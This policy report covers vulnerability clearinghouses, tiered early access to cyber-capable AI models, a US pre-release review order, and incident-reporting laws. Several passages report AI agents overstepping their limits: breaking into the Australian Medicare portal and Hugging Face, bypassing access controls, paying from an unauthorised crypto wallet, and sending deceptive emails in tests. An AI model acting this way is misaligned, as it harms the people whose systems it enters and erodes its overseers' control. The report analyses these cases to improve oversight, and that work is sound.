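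Industry started three projects shortly before the government announced Gold Eagle. The Linux Foundation's Akrites coordinates the disclosure of flaws, Chainguard's Athena organises findings, and Lightwell, from IBM and Red Hat, sells fixes. Luta Security notes that Gold Eagle, which was supposed to reduce duplication, overlaps with all three.

Alex Stamos, the security chief of Corridor, a company that secures AI-written code, sees no need for the government to step in because "the private sector is doing a great job here". But he told Cybersecurity Dive that the government should restaff CISA, which Congress had already tasked with raising awareness of vulnerabilities, and rebuild the agency's relationships with operators. He mainly objects to creating a new body and to putting it under the Treasury, whose role is a separate dispute.

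Lorenc has a commercial interest too, since his company runs Athena, but he is more favourable to Gold Eagle. He thinks the government has an important role in telling people about a flaw and what they can do about it. Government agencies know which industries foreign hackers and criminals are targeting, which private hubs often don't. They can use this knowledge to rank flaws without revealing its source. Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, told GovCIO that sharing through Gold Eagle could be particularly valuable for smaller operators and local governments that cannot track new flaws on their own. A service that sells fixes is less likely to reach these operators and governments.

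Private hubs may well be enough for popular open-source software, where large companies have a direct interest in paying for repairs. The case for government involvement is stronger for old industrial equipment, flaws that affect many suppliers at once, and operators with little money. Gold Eagle could handle these cases and leave most ordinary ones to the hubs.

With four hubs, however, a finder has to know which one to tell. Lorenc expects that "there's going to be some flowchart about who you tell in what order". Reporting would be simpler if finders could tell any hub and the hubs passed the case to the right place. The hubs could catch most duplicates by sharing a case number and the name of the affected software, without copying the details of the flaw into four databases.

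### A target for attackers

A database of unpatched flaws would be extremely useful to an attacker. Moussouris asked why anyone would hack more than a thousand software projects and companies "if you can hit the bug jackpot all in one place". Some of this risk already exists because maintainers and vendors hold these reports, but an attacker who broke into one vendor would get only that vendor's flaws. Gold Eagle could hold flaws from hundreds of vendors. It may also hold working exploits that people submitted to prove the flaws were real.

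A recent breach at the Treasury, which leads Gold Eagle, has made this concern more pressing. On November 24 the department's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions, disclosed unauthorised access to "a limited subset of its systems". Companies that file these reports had noticed problems since automated submissions stopped on November 18. FinCEN has not said whether the intrusion caused the outage, which systems the intruders reached or what data they saw, according to Constantin (2026), in *FinCEN hack*.

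A FinCEN spokesperson said in Greig (2026), *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident*, that investigators had found no evidence that the intruders breached two important databases, one of the banks' reports and one of who owns companies. This early finding covers only those two databases, so it remains unclear what, if anything, the intruders took. Nobody had claimed responsibility, and the FBI and CISA were helping to investigate.

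The breach came up on December 1, when leaders from four financial regulators testified to the House Financial Services Committee. Representative Pete Sessions brought up public anxiety about whether attackers would target government databases next. Maxine Waters, the committee's senior Democrat, cited the FinCEN breach in questioning how seriously the administration's regulators took cyber threats. *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the officials assured the committee they were vigilant.

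Nothing in the public accounts connects the breach to Gold Eagle. The clearinghouse keeps its cases in VINCE, which Carnegie Mellon hosts, and FinCEN has no known role in running it. The intruders therefore probably did not reach the vulnerability reports, though the Treasury does not seem to have said so publicly. The department could easily confirm this, and companies deciding whether to submit an unpatched flaw would want to know.

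The two agencies most involved in Gold Eagle have had other security failures. Greig notes that hackers broke into the Treasury in 2024 and reached computers used by the secretary and deputy secretary at the time. Luta Security notes that CISA left keys to its Amazon cloud accounts in a public code repository for six months. These cases didn't involve Gold Eagle, but they are reasons to plan for a breach.

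Officials said in July that they were building a secure way to distribute reports, but did not explain how it would work. Whatever technology they use, Gold Eagle could store exploits separately from descriptions, delete the exploits once a patch was out, and give each participant access only to cases that concern its own software. It could also keep an up-to-date list of contacts, so that every affected maintainer would hear within hours if somebody stole the reports.

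Taking fewer cases would help as well. If Gold Eagle accepted only the 30 dangerous flaws a week from the example, and maintainers fixed each one within four weeks, Gold Eagle would hold at most about 120 unpatched flaws. If it accepted all 300 a week and the backlog grew as before, it would hold 5,200 after a year. The smaller store would still need strong protection, because it would contain the flaws that attackers want most.

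## Who should get the most capable models first?

Early access to a new AI model does the most good when it goes first to the makers of widely used software and to security firms that look after small operators, because their work protects many organisations at once. They have only a few months to use it, because models that anyone can download have recently matched the leading closed models on cyber tasks after four to seven months. A government review before release can use up part of that time. The US government now helps choose some of the early users, under rules it completed in August 2026 but had not published as of September.

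### What a head start is worth

A head start gives defenders time to use a model to find and repair flaws in their own systems while attackers have nothing as good. Its value depends on how long it lasts, how many systems the early users can protect, and how quickly operators install the patches.

Suppose one company makes the pump controllers in 2,000 water plants. If the manufacturer has the model, it can find 50 flaws in the controller's code, fix them and offer every plant the same update. If the 20 largest plants have the model instead, they may find the same flaws, but they have to report them to the manufacturer and wait for a fix. However, the manufacturer won't discover that one plant has connected a controller to the internet with its default password, because someone has to examine that plant's own network to find that.

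A lab only partly controls the lead that early access gives defenders. It decides when the public gets its model and with which safeguards, but it can't stop a rival from publishing an equally capable one.

### Project Glasswing

In April, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and offered it to 11 named partners, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and could scan both their own code and open-source code, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Once their free credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) the model read and $125 per million it wrote. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

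On June 2 Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. The new group included power, water and health care organisations, which the first group had covered poorly, and each member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This measure favours large software suppliers, since an attack on a single rural hospital would affect far fewer people.

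*Project Glasswing* (2026), the project's first update, reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity by May 22. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. But Anthropic did not give the total number of the 10,000 that partners had fixed.

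Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 flaws in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical. About 91% were real, but only 62% deserved the rating. Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Many of the reports were recent, and some patches may have gone uncounted. By November, though, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of all the flaws Anthropic had reported.

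The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denied that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Epoch AI's review partly supports his first point, because earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much funding. Anthropic can't describe unpatched flaws without helping attackers, but it could publish how many flaws each industry's partners had found and fixed, which would show whether the head start had led to repairs.

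### From a short list to tiers of access

Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced short lists of partners with access tiers, in which users who pass stricter checks get fewer refusals. On October 6, Anthropic moved Glasswing members to the top tier of its Cyber Verification Program. The table draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

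| Tier | Meant for | Main uses | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, individual researchers | Investigating attacks, checking suspected flaws | Identity check and secure login; Anthropic aims to decide within two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Firms and in-house teams that test defences by attacking them | Authorised break-ins, writing exploits | Up to 75 users, background checks, company-controlled devices |
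| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Teams that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | The riskiest authorised tests | Up to 25 users; Anthropic reviews applications with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Most approved defenders | Reviewing code, responding to incidents, testing patches | Identity check, monitoring, limits on use |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved specialists | Finding unknown flaws, confirming exploits | Same kinds of control, with approval for more sensitive work |

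On OpenAI's own set of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits, the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber model in the Daybreak Red tier completed 95%. The general model completed 2% in the Daybreak Blue tier and 1.5% with its normal safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) notes that many defenders had been running into frequent refusals. A hospital in the Blue tier can get help reviewing code or responding to an attack, but little help proving that a flaw is exploitable.

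OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to organisations in its Daybreak programme. Paying ChatGPT customers were to get it "in the coming days", but only a small trusted group would get its strongest cyber abilities, according to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The model reached the public almost at once, so the early users' advantage depends mainly on the safeguards on the public version.

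The same day, September 3, OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for defenders with few resources, including water systems, electricity grid operators and community banks. It wants them to use the subsidised access within six months. About 2,000 organisations and workspaces already had Daybreak access. Even if all of them were water utilities, they would make up little more than 1% of the roughly 170,000 US drinking water and wastewater systems.

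OpenAI also helps with repairs. In Patch the Planet, a project with the security firm Trail of Bits, experts check the model's findings and test patches before maintainers see them. OpenAI's *Daybreak* lists 1,885 findings in 65 open-source projects and 661 patches, of which maintainers accepted 458, or about one for every four findings. Anthropic's ratio is about one in eight, but it is based on reports to maintainers rather than findings, so the two aren't directly comparable. Maintainers accepted more than two thirds of OpenAI's patches, which suggests that it is worth sending a tested patch with a report.

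### The government's place in the queue

Under Section 3 of EO 14409, the government sees a model first, then trusted partners, then the public. The NSA and other agencies maintain a classified test of models' cyber ability. The NSA's director decides whether a model is a covered frontier model after consulting officials including the National Cyber Director, CISA's director and the president's science and technology adviser. A developer can ask for this decision while still developing the model.

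If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it. The terms must protect the developer's confidential information and intellectual property, and they can limit what the government does with the model. The developer and the government may then choose the partners together. CISA's task of getting defensive tools to small operators includes covered models "where appropriate". Section 3 states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model.

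The order sets no minimum time between the partners' access and public release, so a lab could follow every step and still give its partners only a few days. That would be enough time to start looking for vulnerabilities, but not to fix many of them.

The NSA decides which models get the label, and developers can't refuse it, although they can decline to share a model. In Breaking Defense (2026), Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute objected that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body such as NIST. A published test could show attackers which abilities the NSA considers most dangerous, but the NSA could tell each developer its own result without publishing the test. The order only requires it to share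 assessments "as appropriate".

Trump had planned to sign a similar order in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after technology executives objected. The May draft asked for access up to 90 days before release, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) found that the cut to 30 days was the only substantive change.

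### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The voluntary framework was due on August 1. On August 4 White House staff went through it with invited companies, but the administration did not plan to release it. An official told Axios that the government doesn't have to broadcast everything that is unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

*Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) describes some of the framework's contents, based on accounts from people briefed at the meetings. The framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. During a review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed records of who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were almost ready for release. It was unclear who could become a trusted partner,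 or whether a foreign government could. Whether foreign governments can take part matters to US operators too, because they use software made abroad.

Secrecy may also reduce participation. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports that companies that were not briefed may stay out because they know too little about the review. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that smaller labs worried customers would prefer models that appeared to have government approval.

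By September 3, federal agencies had been sued in the dispute, as Hale (2026) reports in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. A week later the framework was still unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). There seems to be no public account of a model that has gone through the whole process. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted "access to all the models" but did not name the companies taking part.

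The government influenced access before the framework existed. On June 12 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which temporarily ended public access to them. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose participation it shared with officials. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that a company watching these events would not feel free to refuse. The centre is a left-leaning critic of the administration, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also called the arrangement "de facto licensing". The GPT-5.6 case supports them, since OpenAI had planned an open launch before the government's request.

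### How long does the lead last?

The best current estimate is that open-weight models trail frontier models by four to seven months, which the AI Security Institute measured in July. A later case is consistent with that estimate. In November, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched Claude Mythos 5, which was then five months old. Mythos 5 succeeded Mythos Preview, so by this measure the lead that Glasswing partners gained in April lasted about seven months at most.

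Anthropic had predicted in June that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Attackers need only one such model with public weights. A foreign government might have one sooner, because a developer has a model before it publishes the weights. Defenders would therefore do better to plan for four or five months than for seven.

The next table shows how much of the lead remains for installing patches, counted from the day the developer could first have shared the model. It treats a month as 30 days and assumes that partners wait for the review to finish, that they then need 30 days to find and confirm a flaw, and that the software's maker needs another 14 days to write a patch. The 14 days match the average Anthropic gave in May for serious flaws, though that average probably leaves out the many flaws still waiting for a patch.

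| Open-weight models catch up after | Days left after a 30-day review | Days left after the 90-day review in the May draft |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 46 | None |
| 5 months | 76 | 16 |
| 7 months | 136 | 76 |

An office network that patches within five days would be safe in every case except a four-month lead with a 90-day review. A plant that stops once a quarter could wait up to 91 days to install the patch, so it would be sure to install it in time only with a seven-month lead and a 30-day review. With a four-month lead and a 30-day review, about half of such plants would stop in time, if their stops were spread evenly over the quarter.

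The cut from 90 days to 30 may thus have helped defenders as well as the labs that wanted to release sooner. The table is too pessimistic if the government finds flaws during its review and reports them immediately. A developer can also shorten the review, because 30 days is a maximum. The most useful change would be to let a few major software makers start using the model during the review, though the order puts the government first.

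Section 3 cannot lengthen the lead by slowing foreign rivals. The August framework left out open-weight models, and a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said a voluntary US programme was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese ones. Officials were considering adding open-weight models, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). The administration also wants American open-weight models to become the world's first choice, Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports. Cheap models would help small defenders, but they would shorten the lead as they improved.

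### Large firms or small operators?

Large technology firms and banks can use a new model immediately because they have engineers to check its findings, own much of the code they need to fix, and can meet a lab's security conditions. A failure at a large bank could also harm many other firms. Banks' fear of an outage in payment systems helped draw the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, into AI policy, according to *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026).

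Small utilities and hospitals may need more help because they have older equipment and fewer people, but the conditions of access can shut them out. From December 15, even Anthropic's easiest tier requires phishing-resistant login and no longer accepts long-lived access keys, while some water systems struggle to change default passwords. Relaxing the conditions would be a poor solution because an intruder in a badly protected utility could then use its account.

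Small operators can instead benefit from a model without using it directly. A security firm could search the networks of several hundred utilities and send each one a short list of repairs. OpenAI lets approved security firms build its cyber models into their products, and its partners announced more than 35 such products and services in September. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a similar plan, in which customers receive a patch or an alert but cannot give the model instructions. Such services are the best answer to the shortage of places if small operators can pay for them and have someone to make the repairs.

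The government could make the choice of partners fairer by publishing its selection criteria and the number of partners in each industry, without naming every partner. Without published criteria, critics can reasonably suspect favouritism. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical administration that admits one political party's national committee before an election and leaves out the other's. Useful criteria would be how many systems a partner's repairs reach, whether it can make those repairs during its head start, and whether others already protect the same systems.

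### Does wider access mean more leaks?

More users give an attacker more chances to steal an account or bribe an employee. If each partner has a 0.1% chance of leaking access this way each month, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak over five months is about 22% with 50 partners and 63% with 200. With 2,000, a leak is almost certain. The 0.1% is invented, but for any small risk per partner, the chance of a leak rises with the number of partners, so a large programme has to be able to survive one.

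If the model's weights stay with the lab, the lab can cut off a thief who steals an account by closing it once the theft is noticed, but it can't recall stolen weights. Limits on users, hardware security keys and records of use help the lab notice sooner. The thief could still keep any exploits the model had already written, which is a good reason to give most operators patches and alerts instead of direct access.

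A model with fewer safeguards can also cause harm without being stolen. Nolan reports that in AI Security Institute tests in July, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including sending deceptive emails. The institute had given the models internet access and switched off key safeguards. OpenAI advises Daybreak users to run such work in isolated environments, away from sensitive live systems and the open internet. A small utility may not have an isolated environment, so a specialist firm that does is the safer first recipient.

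### Could the government keep the flaws it finds?

As with flaws submitted to Gold Eagle, the NSA might keep the flaws it finds secret and use them for spying. Early access to a model would add to this concern, because the agency could search widely used software for up to 30 days before the trusted partners could start. The Congressional Research Service expects agencies to explore both offensive and defensive uses through the review. Section 3 requires protection for the developer's secrets, but it does not require the government to tell software makers about the flaws it finds.

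Defenders of government access can reply that the NSA understands how foreign hackers work and may recognise a dangerous ability that a lab has missed. The agency also has less reason to keep a flaw secret if partners will soon search the same code with the same model and probably find it. This second argument is strongest for popular software, which many partners will examine, and much weaker for an obscure industrial controller that no partner makes or uses, where a flaw could stay secret for years.

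The order lets developers restrict how the government uses the model, so a developer's access terms could require officials to report every flaw they find to the software's maker before the trusted partners get access. The NSA would lose some chances to spy, but software makers would begin the head start with a list of flaws to repair. The terms could also require the agency to publish the number of flaws it had reported, which would give outsiders a first sign of whether the review was helping defence.

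## Which incidents must be reported, to whom and how fast?

Most critical infrastructure operators in the United States do not yet have to tell CISA when somebody breaks into their systems. A rule that would give them 72 hours to report a break-in went to the White House for approval on October 1, 2026. California and New York have passed laws that require frontier labs to report AI incidents, but only very serious ones. None of these laws clearly requires a lab to warn an organisation that the lab's AI agent has broken into its systems, as happened in June when an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website.

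### Three kinds of report

| Report | Who usually sends it | Who needs it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability report | Whoever found the flaw | The software's maker | Getting the flaw fixed |
| Cyber incident report | The victim of the attack | A government agency | Getting help, warning others, linking related attacks |
| AI safety incident report | The lab that built the model | A government agency, and anyone the model harmed | Learning when and why models behave dangerously |

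One event can call for all three kinds of report. If an AI agent gets into a company's systems through a software flaw, the software's maker has to fix the flaw, the company has to find out what the agent did, and the lab has to explain why the agent did it. Sending the wrong kind of report can waste time. OpenAI told Australia about its agent's intrusion in an email about a "security vulnerability", and the agency that received it spent the first few days checking whether the flaw was real.

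### The federal rule

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022. Until then the government had relied on voluntary reports from companies, and attacks such as the one on Colonial Pipeline had raised concern about how much it was missing, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The act will require covered operators to report a qualifying incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

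These duties do not apply until CISA issues a final rule. It published a draft in April 2024 and missed the legal deadline of October 2025. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the final version was still pending at the White House on November 10, 2026, and CISA does not seem to have published it since. Major federal rules normally take effect at least 60 days after publication, so operators are unlikely to face the reporting deadlines before February 2027. For now, only civilian federal agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

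The government has not released the final text of the rule, according to Wiley Rein's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, so operators cannot be sure whether it covers them. CISA estimated that the 2024 draft would cover more than 300,000 organisations, including most companies above small-business size in the 16 sectors and some smaller organisations, such as water systems serving more than 3,300 people. The draft covered incidents that caused a substantial loss of data or service, seriously affected the safety of equipment, or stopped a company from doing business. Cybersecurity Dive reported in September that CISA was expected to narrow the rule. That would spare small operators some paperwork, but CISA would receive fewer reports of attacks on the operators with the weakest defences.

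CIRCIA protects operators that report. Nobody can sue an operator for submitting a report, and courts cannot accept the report as evidence. The report is exempt from public records requests, and regulators generally cannot use information they got only from the report to penalise the operator. As with the 2015 sharing law, these protections cover only the report, so victims could still sue over the break-in itself.

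An operator that fails to report an incident may lose these protections. CISA can ask the operator for information, issue a subpoena if it does not answer, and refer it to the Justice Department if it ignores the subpoena. CISA may also share what it learns through the subpoena with regulators and prosecutors.

CISA is trying to make voluntary reports more useful. Victims use the form it introduced on November 9 to report whether an incident involved malware, deception, hacking techniques or an insider. The form describes attackers' actions in the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of their methods. Shared terms make it easier for CISA to tell when the same campaign has hit two victims. Mascellino's account of the form includes no question about whether an AI agent acted without instructions. CISA could add one, because the next step after such an incident is to call an AI lab.

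### One attack, several deadlines

A single incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition, according to *CIRCIA Harmonization* (Ampyx Cyber, 2026). Banks have 36 hours to tell their federal regulator about a serious incident. Large power companies have one hour to report certain attacks on grid control systems. Publicly traded companies must tell investors within four business days of deciding that an incident is material. Contractors that hold sensitive federal information will soon have 72 hours to report a breach, according to *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026).

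Some of these differences make sense. A neighbouring power company may need to disconnect equipment within the hour, while investors can wait until the attacked company knows roughly what the attack will cost. But companies waste time describing the same break-in on several forms, often while the same staff are still trying to stop it.

CIRCIA partly remedies this by letting an operator skip the report to CISA if it already gives another federal agency substantially similar information within a similar time, provided that CISA and that agency have agreed to share it. Duties under state law still apply. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Nobody outside the government can check how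 well this worked until the rule's text is public.

### What California and New York require of labs

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
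- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

A California Assembly analysis of the bill describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. All frontier developers must report incidents, according to the law firm ZwillGen, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue can be fined, up to $1 million per violation.

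New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will require large developers to report an incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law, and it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law that includes incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

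California said that the best-known incident of 2026, the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Nobody had died or been injured, which rules out two of the law's four definitions of a reportable incident. The law's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, says Governor Gavin Newsom made a mistake by vetoing an earlier, broader bill, SB 1047. That bill might have applied to the break-in, because it covered some cases in which a model acted without a user's request. It would have given labs 72 hours to report.

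In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) still listed getting the government enough information about serious incidents among California's remaining tasks.

A lower threshold would not be enough, because the state depends on the labs to find and admit to incidents. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement therefore depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI is an advocacy group that wants stricter federal rules, but the Medicare case supports its objection, because OpenAI itself took almost eight weeks to discover what its agent had done.

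### The Medicare portal

Early on June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending in an internal test. It got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or other personal information.

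Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address where members of the public can report security problems. Staff checked the inbox once a day and saw the email about 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived.

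The email came 83 days after the intrusion. For the first 54 days, OpenAI had not yet documented the incident, so a deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened that period. Only closer monitoring of the agents could have done so. Such a deadline could have shortened the remaining 29 days. A 72-hour deadline, counted from August 12, would have required OpenAI to report by August 15, 26 days earlier than it did. California's 15-day deadline would have given it until August 27.

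The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to come forward (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It had wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email*, 2026).

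The government was responsible for some of the delay. Bot Mutiny, citing The Guardian, reports that OpenAI offered a briefing and supporting evidence in its email, but Services Australia did not contact the company for details until September 22. An email about a vulnerability looked like one more tip from the public. If OpenAI had phoned the national cyber agency and said that its own agent had been inside a government system, officials would probably have reacted within hours.

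### The incidents OpenAI has published

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI set up a public web page about agents that had misbehaved. By mid-October it listed 19 incidents, most of them from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one case, an agent bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, an agent made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet it had no permission to use. The four incidents added that week all happened in June, but OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September.

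On September 16 OpenAI announced a procedure for disclosing safety incidents. Any employee can flag a suspected incident, and safety staff then decide how much investigation it needs. OpenAI promises to publish an incident within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases that involve other organisations will take longer, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). OpenAI may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends. Employees who think the company is wrong not to disclose an incident can take the matter to senior leaders.

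The slowest track thus covers the incidents most likely to have victims. Delaying publication makes sense in these cases, since a public notice could show attackers an open flaw in somebody else's system. But the owner of that system needs a private warning straight away. OpenAI could promise a deadline for telling victims, separate from its deadlines for telling the public.

OpenAI adopted the procedure voluntarily, saying that the industry had no common standard for disclosure. It had promised a disclosure procedure after confirming that its agents were behind an incident on a German wiki. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, a European code sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and the wiki incident did not fit neatly into either category. OpenAI's list is useful partly because it includes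 incidents of this kind, which a law that covered only death or damage would miss. However, OpenAI chooses what goes on the list and can change the procedure. A lab that publishes nothing because it has not searched its logs may also look safer than OpenAI.

### An agent in a hospital supplier's network

An invented case shows how the US laws fit together. During a lab's test, an AI agent gets into the network of a large company that delivers medical equipment to patients' homes and copies delivery records for 2,400 patients, 600 from each of four hospitals. Nobody is hurt. The lab finds the intrusion in its logs on day 40 and tells the company on day 42. The table is based on this happening in 2027, with New York's law in force and CIRCIA's rule unchanged from the 2024 draft.

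| Law | Who must report | To whom | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA | Supplier | CISA | Day 45 |
| Federal health privacy rules | Supplier | The four hospitals | Day 102 |
| Federal health privacy rules | Each hospital | Patients, the Department of Health and Human Services, local news media | Day 162 |
| Securities rules | Supplier or lab, if its shares are publicly traded and it judges the incident material | Investors, in a public filing | Four business days after that judgement |
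| California's SB 53 | Lab, but probably not required here | Office of Emergency Services | Day 55 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Lab, but probably not required here | New York State | Day 43 |

The health privacy rules forbid unreasonable delay but allow up to 60 days at each step. A patient could therefore learn of the breach more than five months after the agent copied the records, though state breach laws may require earlier notice. If the supplier also holds sensitive federal information and the agent accessed it, the new contractor rules would add another 72-hour deadline.

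The lab knows the most about the incident but has the fewest duties to report it. Nobody died and the damage is far below $1 billion, so the lab would probably not have to tell California or New York unless its investigation finds that the agent deceived it. CIRCIA requires the organisation that suffers an incident to report it, so the lab would not have to tell CISA about a break-in at the supplier.

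If the lab did not warn the supplier on day 40, the supplier might never find out, and then neither its reporting deadlines nor the hospitals' would start. The lab has a reason to stay silent, because a warning could lead the supplier to sue.

Even if the lab tells the supplier, others may hear nothing. Without the patient records, the health privacy rules would not apply, and the supplier could reasonably argue that the incident was too small to report to CISA. In the Medicare intrusion, too, OpenAI found no sign that personal information was involved. No law in the table requires anyone to tell the maker of the software the agent got in through, other companies that use that software, or other labs whose agents might behave the same way.

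Requiring the lab to tell the supplier and CISA within 72 hours of finding the intrusion would fill most of these gaps. CISA could then warn other companies that use the software, and the supplier would know early enough to check for anything the agent had left behind.

### Fast reports or accurate ones?

A lab that reports within three days will get some things wrong. It may not know what an agent copied, or it may mistake permitted access for a break-in. False alarms waste the recipient's time, and an agency that receives many of them may start to ignore them. Waiting for a complete report avoids these problems but delays the recipient's own investigation. In the Medicare case, OpenAI waited to give a full account, so Services Australia could not look for the damage itself for 29 days.

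The choice is easier if the lab reports twice. The first notice needs only the name of the system, the date of the intrusion, the internet addresses the agent used, what the lab does not yet know, and a staffed telephone number. The victim can use this to search its own logs, which may answer the open questions faster than the lab could alone. A full report can follow a few weeks later. CIRCIA already requires operators to update their first report when they learn something substantially new.

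CIRCIA's 72 hours begin when there is a reasonable belief that an incident has happened, while New York's begin when the lab determines that one has. A lab that investigates for a month before making that determination could report a month late and still meet New York's deadline. Reasonable belief is a better trigger, though lawyers will argue about when it began.

### Should the public see the reports?

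SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, the Office of Emergency Services writes an annual report for the governor and legislature that anonymises and combines the incidents. Labs may be more candid as a result, and attackers learn less about unfixed flaws. But there are so few frontier labs that anonymity is difficult. A summary detailed enough for researchers to use might identify the lab, while other labs would learn nothing from a vague one. Labs might also wait up to a year for the report.

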